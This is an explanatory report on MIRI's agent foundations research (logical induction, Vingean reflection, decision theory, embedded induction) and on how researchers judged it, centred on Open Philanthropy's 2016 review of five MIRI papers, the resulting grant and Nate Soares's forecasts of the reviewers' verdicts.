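# What AI researchers have made of MIRI's formal work, and how their enthusiasm has been measured

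## What MIRI's formal work is, and what it would mean for it to be relevant

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first they wanted to bring such systems about as fast as possible. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), traces this haste to an assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think the assumption completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable system pursue goals that serve human interests. It took its present name in January 2013, explaining that the name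 suited "our shifting priorities toward more technical research" (MIRI 2013). For the next few years its main research programme was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) should reason and decide, including about itself.

MIRI has done this work outside academia, with donors' money. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder listed in EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million. MIRI's researchers also explain their work and motives in a style unlike most academic papers. So an academic may ignore MIRI because of the mathematics, because of the style, or because they never came across its papers.

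Few researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, took up MIRI's formal work. What that shows depends a good deal on what the work was and what it was for.

### The four problems

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) proposed six research topics. One concerns how a system learns what to value, and another concerns whether it accepts correction or shutdown, which MIRI calls corrigibility. The other four make up highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Most of the dispute about expert enthusiasm concerns HRAD.

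Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, for example, would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. The laws of probability do not allow this, because they require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If the digit really is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a reasoner who obeys the laws perfectly must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish ignorance that more thinking could remove, such as not knowing a digit of pi, from ignorance that it could not, such as not knowing how an unseen coin landed. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Yet real reasoners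 constantly face uncertainty of the kind it cannot represent. An engineer, for example, may have every line of a program's code and still not know what it will output. Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them.

Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself. For example, a program that has written a better version of itself must decide whether to hand over control. It cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. Instead, it has to argue in general terms that the successor reasons in the same way it does, and that since its own reasoning is sound, the successor's is too. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic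 cannot prove its own consistency, so a program that trusts only proofs has trouble certifying a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with the checking that engineers already do. Existing techniques could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An artificial general running a war would be harder to check, since much of its value lies in strategies that nobody thought of beforehand.

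MIRI's standard puzzle in decision theory is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that follows causal decision theory, a leading philosophical account of rational choice, treats the copy's move as fixed and compares its own options. Defecting earns it 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. So the program defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two runs of the same deterministic code must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes were 2 each or 1 each, and the program would have done better by cooperating.

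Something has clearly gone wrong here, but a general rule that fixes it is hard to state. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the same algorithm in a different programming language should count as a copy, and whether a program that makes the same move only 98% of the time should. They point to some progress, including a working model in which programs read each other's source code and some cooperate without becoming exploitable.

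That leaves induction, or learning to predict, by an agent that is part of the world it predicts. Ray Solomonoff gave an idealised account of prediction in 1964. His predictor considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates those weights as observations arrive one bit at a time. Marcus Hutter later extended the idea to AIXI, an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts. Both accounts place the agent outside its environment, with a narrow channel between the two, but a real computer is part of its environment. A robot that forecasts the temperature of a small room, for example, has to allow for the heat of its own processor, which depends on how long it spends forecasting.

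Soares and Fallenstein give a stranger example, a genetic algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set to make an oscillator and described in 2002. It turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would not have produced this result. For an agent inside the world, the open questions are which environments count as possible (they must at least contain the agent), what makes one simpler than another, and how to score the agent's performance.

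### The case for working on them

This work doesn't look much like engineering, but Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain why it might still come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because, unlike in arithmetic, no step follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. No computer can build that tree, but a programmer who has the description knows what a practical program should approximate, and without it would have little reason to trust any particular shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system out of shortcuts.

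Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had many conversations with MIRI about its reasons and often came away without a crisp statement of them. Dewey and colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of the argument. None satisfied them, and in 2017 Dewey fell back on a simple one, in wording that was partly Dewey's own and partly that of Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. In paraphrase:

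1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers do not know what they are doing and will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
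4. So designers who lack such a description will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. The right course is to understand the matter deeply, and to start with that description.
5. The argument does not rest on any specific failure, or on a link between a specific failure and a specific HRAD problem. It rests on the value of fundamental understanding against problems that nobody has foreseen.

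Strictly speaking, the argument ends at step 4, and step 5 is a comment on it. That comment creates a problem, because if no specific failure is at stake, nobody can test the work by checking whether it prevents one. Dewey compared the work to basic science, where people such as Maxwell and Turing set out to clear up a confusion and found things that few could have predicted. That is a respectable record, but it only includes the attempts that succeeded.

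Nate Soares, who then headed MIRI, thought this a decent summary but asked for step 3 to say that designers can make many seemingly small mistakes early on that leave the eventual system extremely hard to align. Soares compared this to a decision from the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the front, which has been a major source of security holes ever since. Soares did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be literally free of bugs, or literally proven safe, before it was worth running. Soares also did not think that a serious flaw would usually mean catastrophe. Soares thought the system would most likely not work, and that another likely result was a system so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it.

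Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems than step 5 does. MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind, such as a system whose objective matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges as it grows stronger. But it did not match each research problem to a particular failure. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with it, and because people who understand how a system reasons can better direct that reasoning. In comments on Open Philanthropy's review of its papers, MIRI had already denied that its target was a kind of theorem-prover, saying that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

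Critics who object that nobody will ever prove a large neural network safe are therefore arguing against something MIRI did not propose. A much better objection is to doubt step 2 and argue that engineers can learn enough from working systems and their early failures to get by without a theory of ideal reasoning.

### Relevant to what?

When a machine-learning researcher calls HRAD irrelevant, or shows no interest in it, they may be judging whether it would help anyone train, repair or understand a system that exists today. MIRI promised very little of that kind. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as giving a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a theory of reliable decision-making may be too idealised to implement directly. A practitioner who finds no immediate use for these papers is therefore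 not disagreeing with the people who wrote them.

A different judgement concerns future safety, meaning whether HRAD would help people make advanced systems safe if those systems are built with machine learning. This is much closer to what the five-step case needs, but it is harder to judge because it requires forecasting what those systems will be like as well as understanding the mathematics. The answer also depends on what one expects the theory to deliver. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four arguments for HRAD. The most modest, incidental utility, is that HRAD sheds some light on some safety problems, without claiming that it is more useful than other research. The deconfusion argument is that even if the theory never becomes exact, researchers who are less confused about what agency is will have a better chance of seeing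 what could go wrong and fixing it. The precise specification argument requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. The prediction argument requires one exact enough to predict roughly what an arbitrary agent will do, even if that agent is an opaque neural network.

Rice and Manheim express the difference between the two ambitious versions in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict system x in a satisfying way. Precise specification needs a theory that makes ∃x P(x) true, so one such system is enough. Prediction needs ∀x P(x), which covers every system that anyone might build. This difference is large if machine learning produces the first very capable systems, because a recipe for one well-understood agent of another design helps only if somebody builds that agent instead. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for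 prediction, although some critics seem to have taken it for the goal. John Wentworth, a safety researcher, does argue for it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, instead expects MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to support further layers of theory, and doubts that an imprecise theory so many steps removed from alignment can contribute much to it.

HRAD can also be judged as basic science, apart from any use it might have. The digit of pi example shows a real gap in probability theory, and a good way of filling it would be worth having even if nobody ever built an advanced AI. Logicians, philosophers and probability theorists have at least as good a claim to judge this as people who train neural networks, but Rice and Manheim observe that none of the disciplines HRAD draws on has embraced the work or fully evaluated it.

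Work can succeed by one of these judgements and fail by another. Shannon's ideal chess player was useless as a program but excellent science, and a theorem can be deep and correct without making anyone safer. The judgements are still related. If future systems resemble present ones, people who expect HRAD to make future systems safe should be able to explain why it offers so little for present ones. People arguing about expert opinion often switch from one judgement to another, usually without saying so.

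### How people have measured enthusiasm

Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics partly because few people were working on them. They left out program verification, which they thought absolutely crucial, mainly because it already had a vibrant research community. The lack of other researchers on their topics in 2014 is therefore not evidence about the merit of the work. Researchers' response after MIRI published might provide some, and there are five measures of that response.

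- Commissioned reviews record what a few qualified people think after reading particular papers closely. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the review form opens by asking for the main questions of the paper, so a reader can check whether the reviewer understood it. The wider review led the funder to a tentative and unfavourable view of HRAD's potential to reduce risk.
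- The number of advocates is a count of researchers outside MIRI who argue that the work is important. It registers only strong conviction. Someone who finds a paper sound, even impressive, and then goes back to other work adds as little to the count as someone who has never heard of MIRI.
- Surveys record brief answers from a large part of the field. Their weakness is exposure, the share of respondents who have read enough of the work to hold an informed opinion about it.
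- Citations and follow-on work record use. A citation costs its author almost nothing and may be hostile, so a paper that extends one of MIRI's results is better evidence than another entry in a bibliography.
- Money and people record what funders pay for and what researchers, including MIRI's own, choose to do all day. These choices involve a real comparison, because a year on logical uncertainty is a year away from something else. They also depend on how much time people think is left. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its own retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and a researcher can drop a problem that still looks important because nobody seems likely to solve it in time.

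## The 2016 review of five MIRI papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money, if any, to give MIRI. It later explained that its staff had found the research especially hard to evaluate because the work often fits no academic subfield and few people clearly have the background to judge it. So Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to read individual papers closely, and it published much of what they wrote.

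### How the review worked

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were HRAD work. One was about reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty: two companion papers, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and logical induction, which MIRI presented in person because it had not yet written it up.

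Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of papers that leaned towards newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would be likely to contribute anything valuable. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have worked on with MIRI. The five papers were therefore not simply MIRI's best work. Unlike Open Philanthropy, Soares (2016) counted the two companion papers as a single result in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. That left room on his list for a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory (how players can all reason about one another while giving some weight to what the others will really do), which was never sent to the reviewers. The sample was a reasonable basis for deciding whether MIRI should hire more people, but it is a weaker one for judging agent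 foundations as a whole.

Nick Beckstead, who led the funder's investigation, asked two groups different questions. He asked external reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations, meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. He explicitly excluded AI risk from their review. He asked the technical advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then how much doing more work of this kind would help with AI risk.

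The advisers were Christiano (Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). MIRI (2016) mentioned in its announcement of the grant that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and that Open Philanthropy had said it was also interested in funding similar work. The advisers had thought about AI safety themselves, which few academics had done in 2016, but they also had their own research programme.

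Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy says it also commissioned external reviews from eight people, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Its paper-by-paper account lists seven external reviewers, with two for each written paper except the reflection paper, which had one because someone with the right background was particularly hard to find. It does not explain the difference. Logical induction had no external reviewer because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard a presentation of the result and wrote reviews of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safety. The advisers then met Beckstead, Dewey and Holden Karnofsky for a day to compare impressions.

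Open Philanthropy published every external review of the three finished papers, without the reviewers' names. It also published four of the six adviser reviews of those papers, with permission from three of the four advisers. None of these nine public reviews covers logical induction or Kosoy's draft. Opinions on the draft were "very mixed".

### A logic that vouches for its own proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and HOL (higher-order logic) is the logic behind one popular family of them. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) shows how to make such a program accept the rule "if HOL can prove a statement, then the statement is true". HOL cannot prove this rule on its own, because it would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out.

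Fallenstein and Kumar get the rule by adding an assumption. They start from a copy of HOL defined inside HOL. Earlier work had shown that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it, where a model is a mathematical structure that makes the axioms true. They then assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an enormous infinite set that set theorists often study, and use it to build one model that mirrors the outer logic. Their software proves that a given statement means the same thing in this model as it does outside. So if the inner copy proves the statement, it is true in the model and therefore true outside it.

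The assumption works only once, because the inner copy cannot use it to trust a copy of its own. This matters for a program that replaces itself, because its successor will need to do the same. An example is an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. The paper's second result deals with this by assuming an endless hierarchy of such sets. A program that relies on n of them can approve a successor that relies on n − 1, which can approve one that relies on n − 2, and so on.

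In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the external reviewer called the work an important milestone and, to the reviewer's knowledge, the first system to support arbitrarily deep towers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic on a computer. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that HOL still seemed to lack a working proof checker inside it, which any such program would need. Soares agreed, and said that Ramana Kumar was already leading a follow-up project, but that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares added that MIRI hoped to push developers of verification tools towards tools that can handle systems that change.

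The two technical advisers also respected the paper, and one thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But they doubted whether the problem would ever arise. Both expected advanced AI systems to reason by heuristics and probabilities and use proof occasionally, much as people do. People trust their own judgement without proving it sound, and a probabilistic reasoner could presumably trust itself on the same sort of evidence. One adviser also suggested easier solutions, such as adding enough extra axioms for any fixed number of successors, or letting a system improve one component at a time.

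Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found that it did not help, and that a fixed number of successors treats the symptom without resolving the underlying confusion. He argued that heuristics probably won't work very well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. That is true, but the advisers thought the heuristics would approximate probabilistic reasoning, which might not have the problem. Soares accepted this too. MIRI was trying to turn that intuition into mathematics, and he pointed to logical induction as recent progress. By then the two sides agreed about nearly everything except whether the reflection paper had been a sensible place to start.

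### Probabilities that respect logic

The two companion papers approach the digit-of-pi problem differently. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from the logical relations between statements. It defines an assignment of probabilities as coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up. No program can compute such an assignment, because it would have to identify every theorem, including the output of every computation that ever finishes. But a program can produce a series of improving guesses. Earlier work required only that these guesses approach a coherent assignment over time. This is too weak, because the program could give absurd probabilities to "this computation outputs 7" until it has run the computation, when a probability is no longer needed.

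Inductive coherence adds conditions about sequences of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that some program can write out quickly, in a time that grows only as a power of n. It requires three things:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each statement in a sequence provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to some value.
3. If there are three sequences, and at every n it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

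These conditions are demanding because the program has to be doing well on the nth statement by stage n. Suppose that a quick method lists theorems whose shortest proofs get longer extremely quickly. Let φ be this list, and let every statement in ψ and χ be a contradiction. Exactly one of the three nth statements is then always true, so the sum of their probabilities tends to 1. The probabilities of the contradictions tend to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem at stage n tends to 1, even if the program hasn't found a proof by then.

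The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the conditions, adapted from one that Abram Demski published in 2012. It draws random programs, favouring short ones, and treats what each program prints as a list of claims. It accepts a list if it can find no contradiction with what it has already accepted. The probability of φ is the chance that this process accepts φ. At stage n the algorithm searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions, and the number of possible proofs of that length is roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10.

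Both external reviewers complained about the running time. One pointed out that it is double-exponential, that the paper does not discuss this, and that someone who had to decide soon could not know whether an early guess was close to the final value. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could determine this. The same reviewer was unconvinced that the paper's conditions were the right ones, and did not see, for instance, why a decision-maker should care about sequences in which each statement implies the next. The paper uses that condition to prove that the probability of the nth statement in an endless list of mutually exclusive statements tends to 0, but the reviewer wanted a reason related to making decisions, not a mathematical one. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and had much the same reaction, that the writers were smart but had "no real computer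 science sensibilities". Even so, the reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct and was enthusiastic about the general area.

Soares answered the point about speed by comparing the algorithm with existing theories of ideal prediction, such as Solomonoff's, which no computer can run at all. By that comparison, a doubly exponential algorithm is progress mainly because it is computable. This is a fair answer if the paper describes an ideal, as Shannon did when he described a player of perfect chess. But nobody had shown that an inductively coherent reasoner was perfect at anything. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves thought that further conditions were probably necessary. They gave the example that their method might never assign the sensible probability of 10% to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi being a 7.

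The other external reviewer seems to have missed this, summarizing the paper as an attempt to give the digit a probability of about 1/10 while making the probabilities of all ten possible digits add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the probabilities add up to 1. The reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought that others might reasonably feel differently, and asked for natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Solomonoff's method, applied in the obvious way, treats these as independent guesses, so the probability that all of them hold is zero and the method can never assume the axioms of arithmetic. This is a decent example, but it would have been more useful in the paper.

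In the one published adviser review of this paper, the adviser raised a different objection, which a faster algorithm would not remove. Inductive coherence guarantees only what a system will eventually do. An inductively coherent system could be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time, while a system that misses some pattern could still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. The adviser thought that good research on faulty reasoning would look more like the work on Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward. Researchers noticed that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and they devised a corrected version, double Q-learning, that performed better. Soares did not object to such work but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. As for the focus on eventual behavior, he said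 that the aim was to use simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. This explains why MIRI wrote the paper, but not how an inductively coherent system would behave with limited computing time.

### Learning from answers that arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) considers a learner that uses patterns in the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones, with advice from a set of forecasters. The natural approach is to follow whichever forecaster has done best so far. But larger computations take longer to finish, so the learner has to make more and more predictions before it finds out how the earlier ones turned out.

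They illustrate this with coins. The forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and a fourth 1,000 times, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of the error. A forecaster who correctly gives heads a 50% chance every time loses 0.25 points per prediction, or about 278 points over the 1,111 predictions. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses 1 point for each wrong prediction. If the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads, the gambler is wrong about three of the four coins but loses only 111 points, because 1,000 of the predictions were about the fourth. A learner that follows whoever has the lowest total penalty will then copy the gambler's 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin.

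Their algorithm, EvOp, avoids this problem by comparing two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each was made after the result of the previous one was known. In the coin example, that allows at most one comparison per coin, and the gambler's luck soon runs out. They prove that if one of the forecasters makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence, EvOp's predictions there eventually become just as good. They can guarantee very little about how long this takes, and they write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement".

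One external reviewer checked the proof carefully and found gaps, mainly in Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. This lemma shows that the score of an ideal forecaster cannot get arbitrarily bad. Its proof uses an inequality that limits the probability that a certain sum exceeds M. The inequality holds only if M is a fixed number, but Garrabrant and colleagues had used a quantity that depends on how many comparisons have taken place, which is random. The reviewer showed how this can fail. If M is the sum itself, the sum is certain to reach M, but the formula still gives a probability below 1. The proof also assumed without argument that certain random quantities form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the past only through the one before it. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica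 Taylor wrote a note with the missing arguments. In the revised paper, the proof of the lemma, now Lemma 1, adds up the probabilities for every number of comparisons that could occur, which is close to the remedy the reviewer had outlined.

The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages the forecasters' predictions and gives less weight to those with larger losses. Soares replied that this method fails on the coin example, and the arithmetic above shows that he was right. The reviewer's point about earlier research was stronger. Joulani, György and Szepesvári had already covered unbounded delays in 2013, provided that the delays grow more slowly than the time elapsed. The delays in the coin example grow too fast for their theorem to apply, so MIRI's result was still new. But the revised paper still describes the 2013 work as assuming bounded delays,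 which the reviewer had said was wrong.

The other external reviewer was harsher and thought the paper added very little to what was already known because its setting was too general for useful theory or practice. This reviewer also doubted the coin example. The honest forecaster wins if one averages each forecaster's losses over all possible tosses before choosing the best. Garrabrant and colleagues instead choose the best after each set of tosses and then average, so one of two opposite gamblers always comes out ahead. Both definitions make sense, but the paper's case for giving up the usual measures of performance depends on the second.

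The published adviser review was no more favorable. Assuming that some forecaster is ideal amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well, and the adviser thought this left out most of what makes logical uncertainty hard.

Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the harshest review, which was of one of Soares's own papers, because Soares did not think either companion paper was compelling on its own. One method respects logical relations and the other learns from observed frequencies. A good reasoner should do both, but the obvious ways of doing each turned out not to fit together. MIRI had presented the pair in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) as perhaps its most significant results of the past year, with the two still to be combined. The external reviewers had a link to that post but were asked on the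 form to judge one paper at a time. MIRI later said that the pair had led directly to logical induction.

### How hard the results were to get

The form also asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. Its suggested answers ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it.

The reviewer of the reflection paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, since it requires a level of skill in both metamathematics and software engineering that few people reach in either. One of those 20 could probably finish the programming in well under a year, although some of the ideas needed to plan it were not obvious. *Inductive Coherence* has no estimate because one reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge.

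The two estimates for *Asymptotic Convergence* differ widely. The reviewer who found the holes thought that an expert, such as a postdoc or junior professor, could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and then write a correct proof in perhaps another month or two. The harsher reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. This is partly because the harsher reviewer took the paper to show only an algorithm that finishes in finite time. But the paper's main theorem is that the algorithm's predictions become as good as the best available, and the mistakes were in the proof of that theorem. The longer estimate is therefore more believable. Still, Soares agreed that the algorithm was pretty easy to come up with, and even the longer estimate is only a few months of one person's time.

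This was a sensible question for a funder that wanted to know how able MIRI's newer researchers were. It is less helpful for judging whether an idea is good, since some very useful definitions can be written down in an afternoon.

### Good work on the wrong problem?

The advisers ended each review by rating how promising the work seemed compared with other approaches to safe AI. Open Philanthropy published four of these ratings. The reflection paper got one "fairly typical" and one "less promising than usual". For each of the two companion papers, the adviser hesitated between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance".

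The advisers gave low ratings for different reasons. The adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* rated it low because its technical contribution was too small, but thought it worthwhile for someone to explore this general approach. The adviser who found the reflection paper the most impressive of MIRI's papers felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because the problem would probably never come up and, if it did, there would be plenty of time and easier solutions. The adviser who called the same paper fairly typical thought its assumptions about future AI were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety research, but that its case for relevance was significantly stronger if they held.

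One adviser had dismissed the reflection work partly because people are unlikely to have a strongly principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason. Soares expected the same by default, but concluded that people should try to get that understanding, whereas the adviser concluded that research depending on it would probably never be used. Soares traced this difference to two underlying disagreements. Soares thought it much harder than the advisers did to align smarter-than-human systems without such understanding. Soares also thought it easier for basic research to change which kind of transformative AI comes first, with a shift as large as the one from expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) to deep learning.

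If Soares was right about where the disagreement lay, reading the papers more carefully would not have settled it. Neither question is about logic or learning theory, and the external reviewers had no reason to consider either one. The reviews are good evidence of how strong these papers were, but their evidence about relevance comes from four people's well-informed expectations about the future of AI, not from a finding about MIRI's mathematics. But a person could agree with Soares on both questions and still not want to fund MIRI. Soares acknowledged that the advisers might also doubt whether MIRI's approach could bring about such a shift, and whether MIRI was carrying it out well.

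### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. Both kinds of reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the reflection paper as a notable exception. According to the funder, its advisers thought the total reviewed output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. The comparison is unflattering given that MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covers five items that leaned towards the work of newer staff, and the funder said it could not properly assess one of them, logical induction, until MIRI had written it up.

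It also concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It called this judgement "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's research could have significant value if pursued effectively. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years, or by 2036.

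Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than any other adviser and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he better understood the alignment problem and how MIRI's work could help. That would be a reason to discount the others' pessimism. But people who find a topic promising also tend to spend longer on it, so the optimism may have come first. Christiano's optimism was also relative. One adviser doubted that the reflection paper addressed a real obstacle and cited Christiano's own writing in support.

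Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against this mainly because of its strong reservations about the research. It gave several reasons for still making a grant. Its assessment might be wrong, and few other funders would make up for the mistake. MIRI brought more people and more varied ideas into a field that had few of either. MIRI had also written about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had just started a second research programme, based on machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had put into the review.

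The grant is therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought of the mathematics. It was the largest MIRI had ever received, but the funder remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's core work. In its announcement, MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and most of the criticisms as reasonable, much as Soares had predicted before anyone wrote them. It still maintained that the companion papers had been important steps in the right direction.

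Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. It planned a more thorough reassessment a year after that, and said that to keep funding MIRI, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that agent foundations research was relevant, impressive results from the machine-learning programme, or some other new benefit.

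## What MIRI predicted the reviewers would say

Before the papers went to external reviewers, Nick Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the verdicts, because he thought the predictions might help Open Philanthropy interpret the verdicts. For each paper, he suggested giving the probability that reviewers would find it "good", "bad" or "meh", or would not know what it was. Soares gave probabilities for the first three but not the fourth. He warned that he had not thought too hard about the numbers and would probably change them if he did.

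### How the forecasts did

The table compares his forecasts for the external reviewers with what they wrote. Nobody asked the reviewers to pick one of the three labels, so this report's author assigned the labels in the fifth column based on their comments.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews, as coded | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* (then called "Uniform Coherence") | 20% | 60% | 20% | meh, meh | 0.24 |
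| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | bad, bad | 0.75 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | unpublished | none |
| Reflection paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | good | 1.30 |

The Brier score is a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. Here it is the sum, over the three labels, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the label applied and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Soares averages 0.66 over the five reviews, while someone who knew nothing and gave each label one chance in three would always score 0.67.

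The average depends heavily on how the reviews are coded. If the harsher review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as "bad", the average rises to 0.82. If the reviewer who found holes in *Asymptotic Convergence* but thought them fixable counts as "meh", it falls to 0.57. With so few reviews, the reasons Soares gave are more informative than the score.

He expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find it well written and correct, but to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to be unsure what problem it solved or what use it had. The lukewarm reviews were close to this. He expected *Asymptotic Convergence* to put reviewers off because it presents a problem as one in online learning, the study of predictors that learn as results arrive, though the problem does not really fit there. He also expected reviewers to complain that the paper ignored that field's usual simplifications. They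 did, but both reviews were worse than the "meh" he thought most likely.

Soares had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did find such flaws, in the form of gaps in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, though the reviewer never called the theorem false. MIRI later filled the gaps.

The reflection paper, by contrast, received more praise than predicted. Soares thought a few people would find the result very cool, most would not understand it, and a few would dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. But the paper's only external reviewer was a specialist, who found it exceptionally well written. The predicted 10% chance of "good" may have been reasonable for a typical computer scientist but too low for one of the few who could follow the paper easily.

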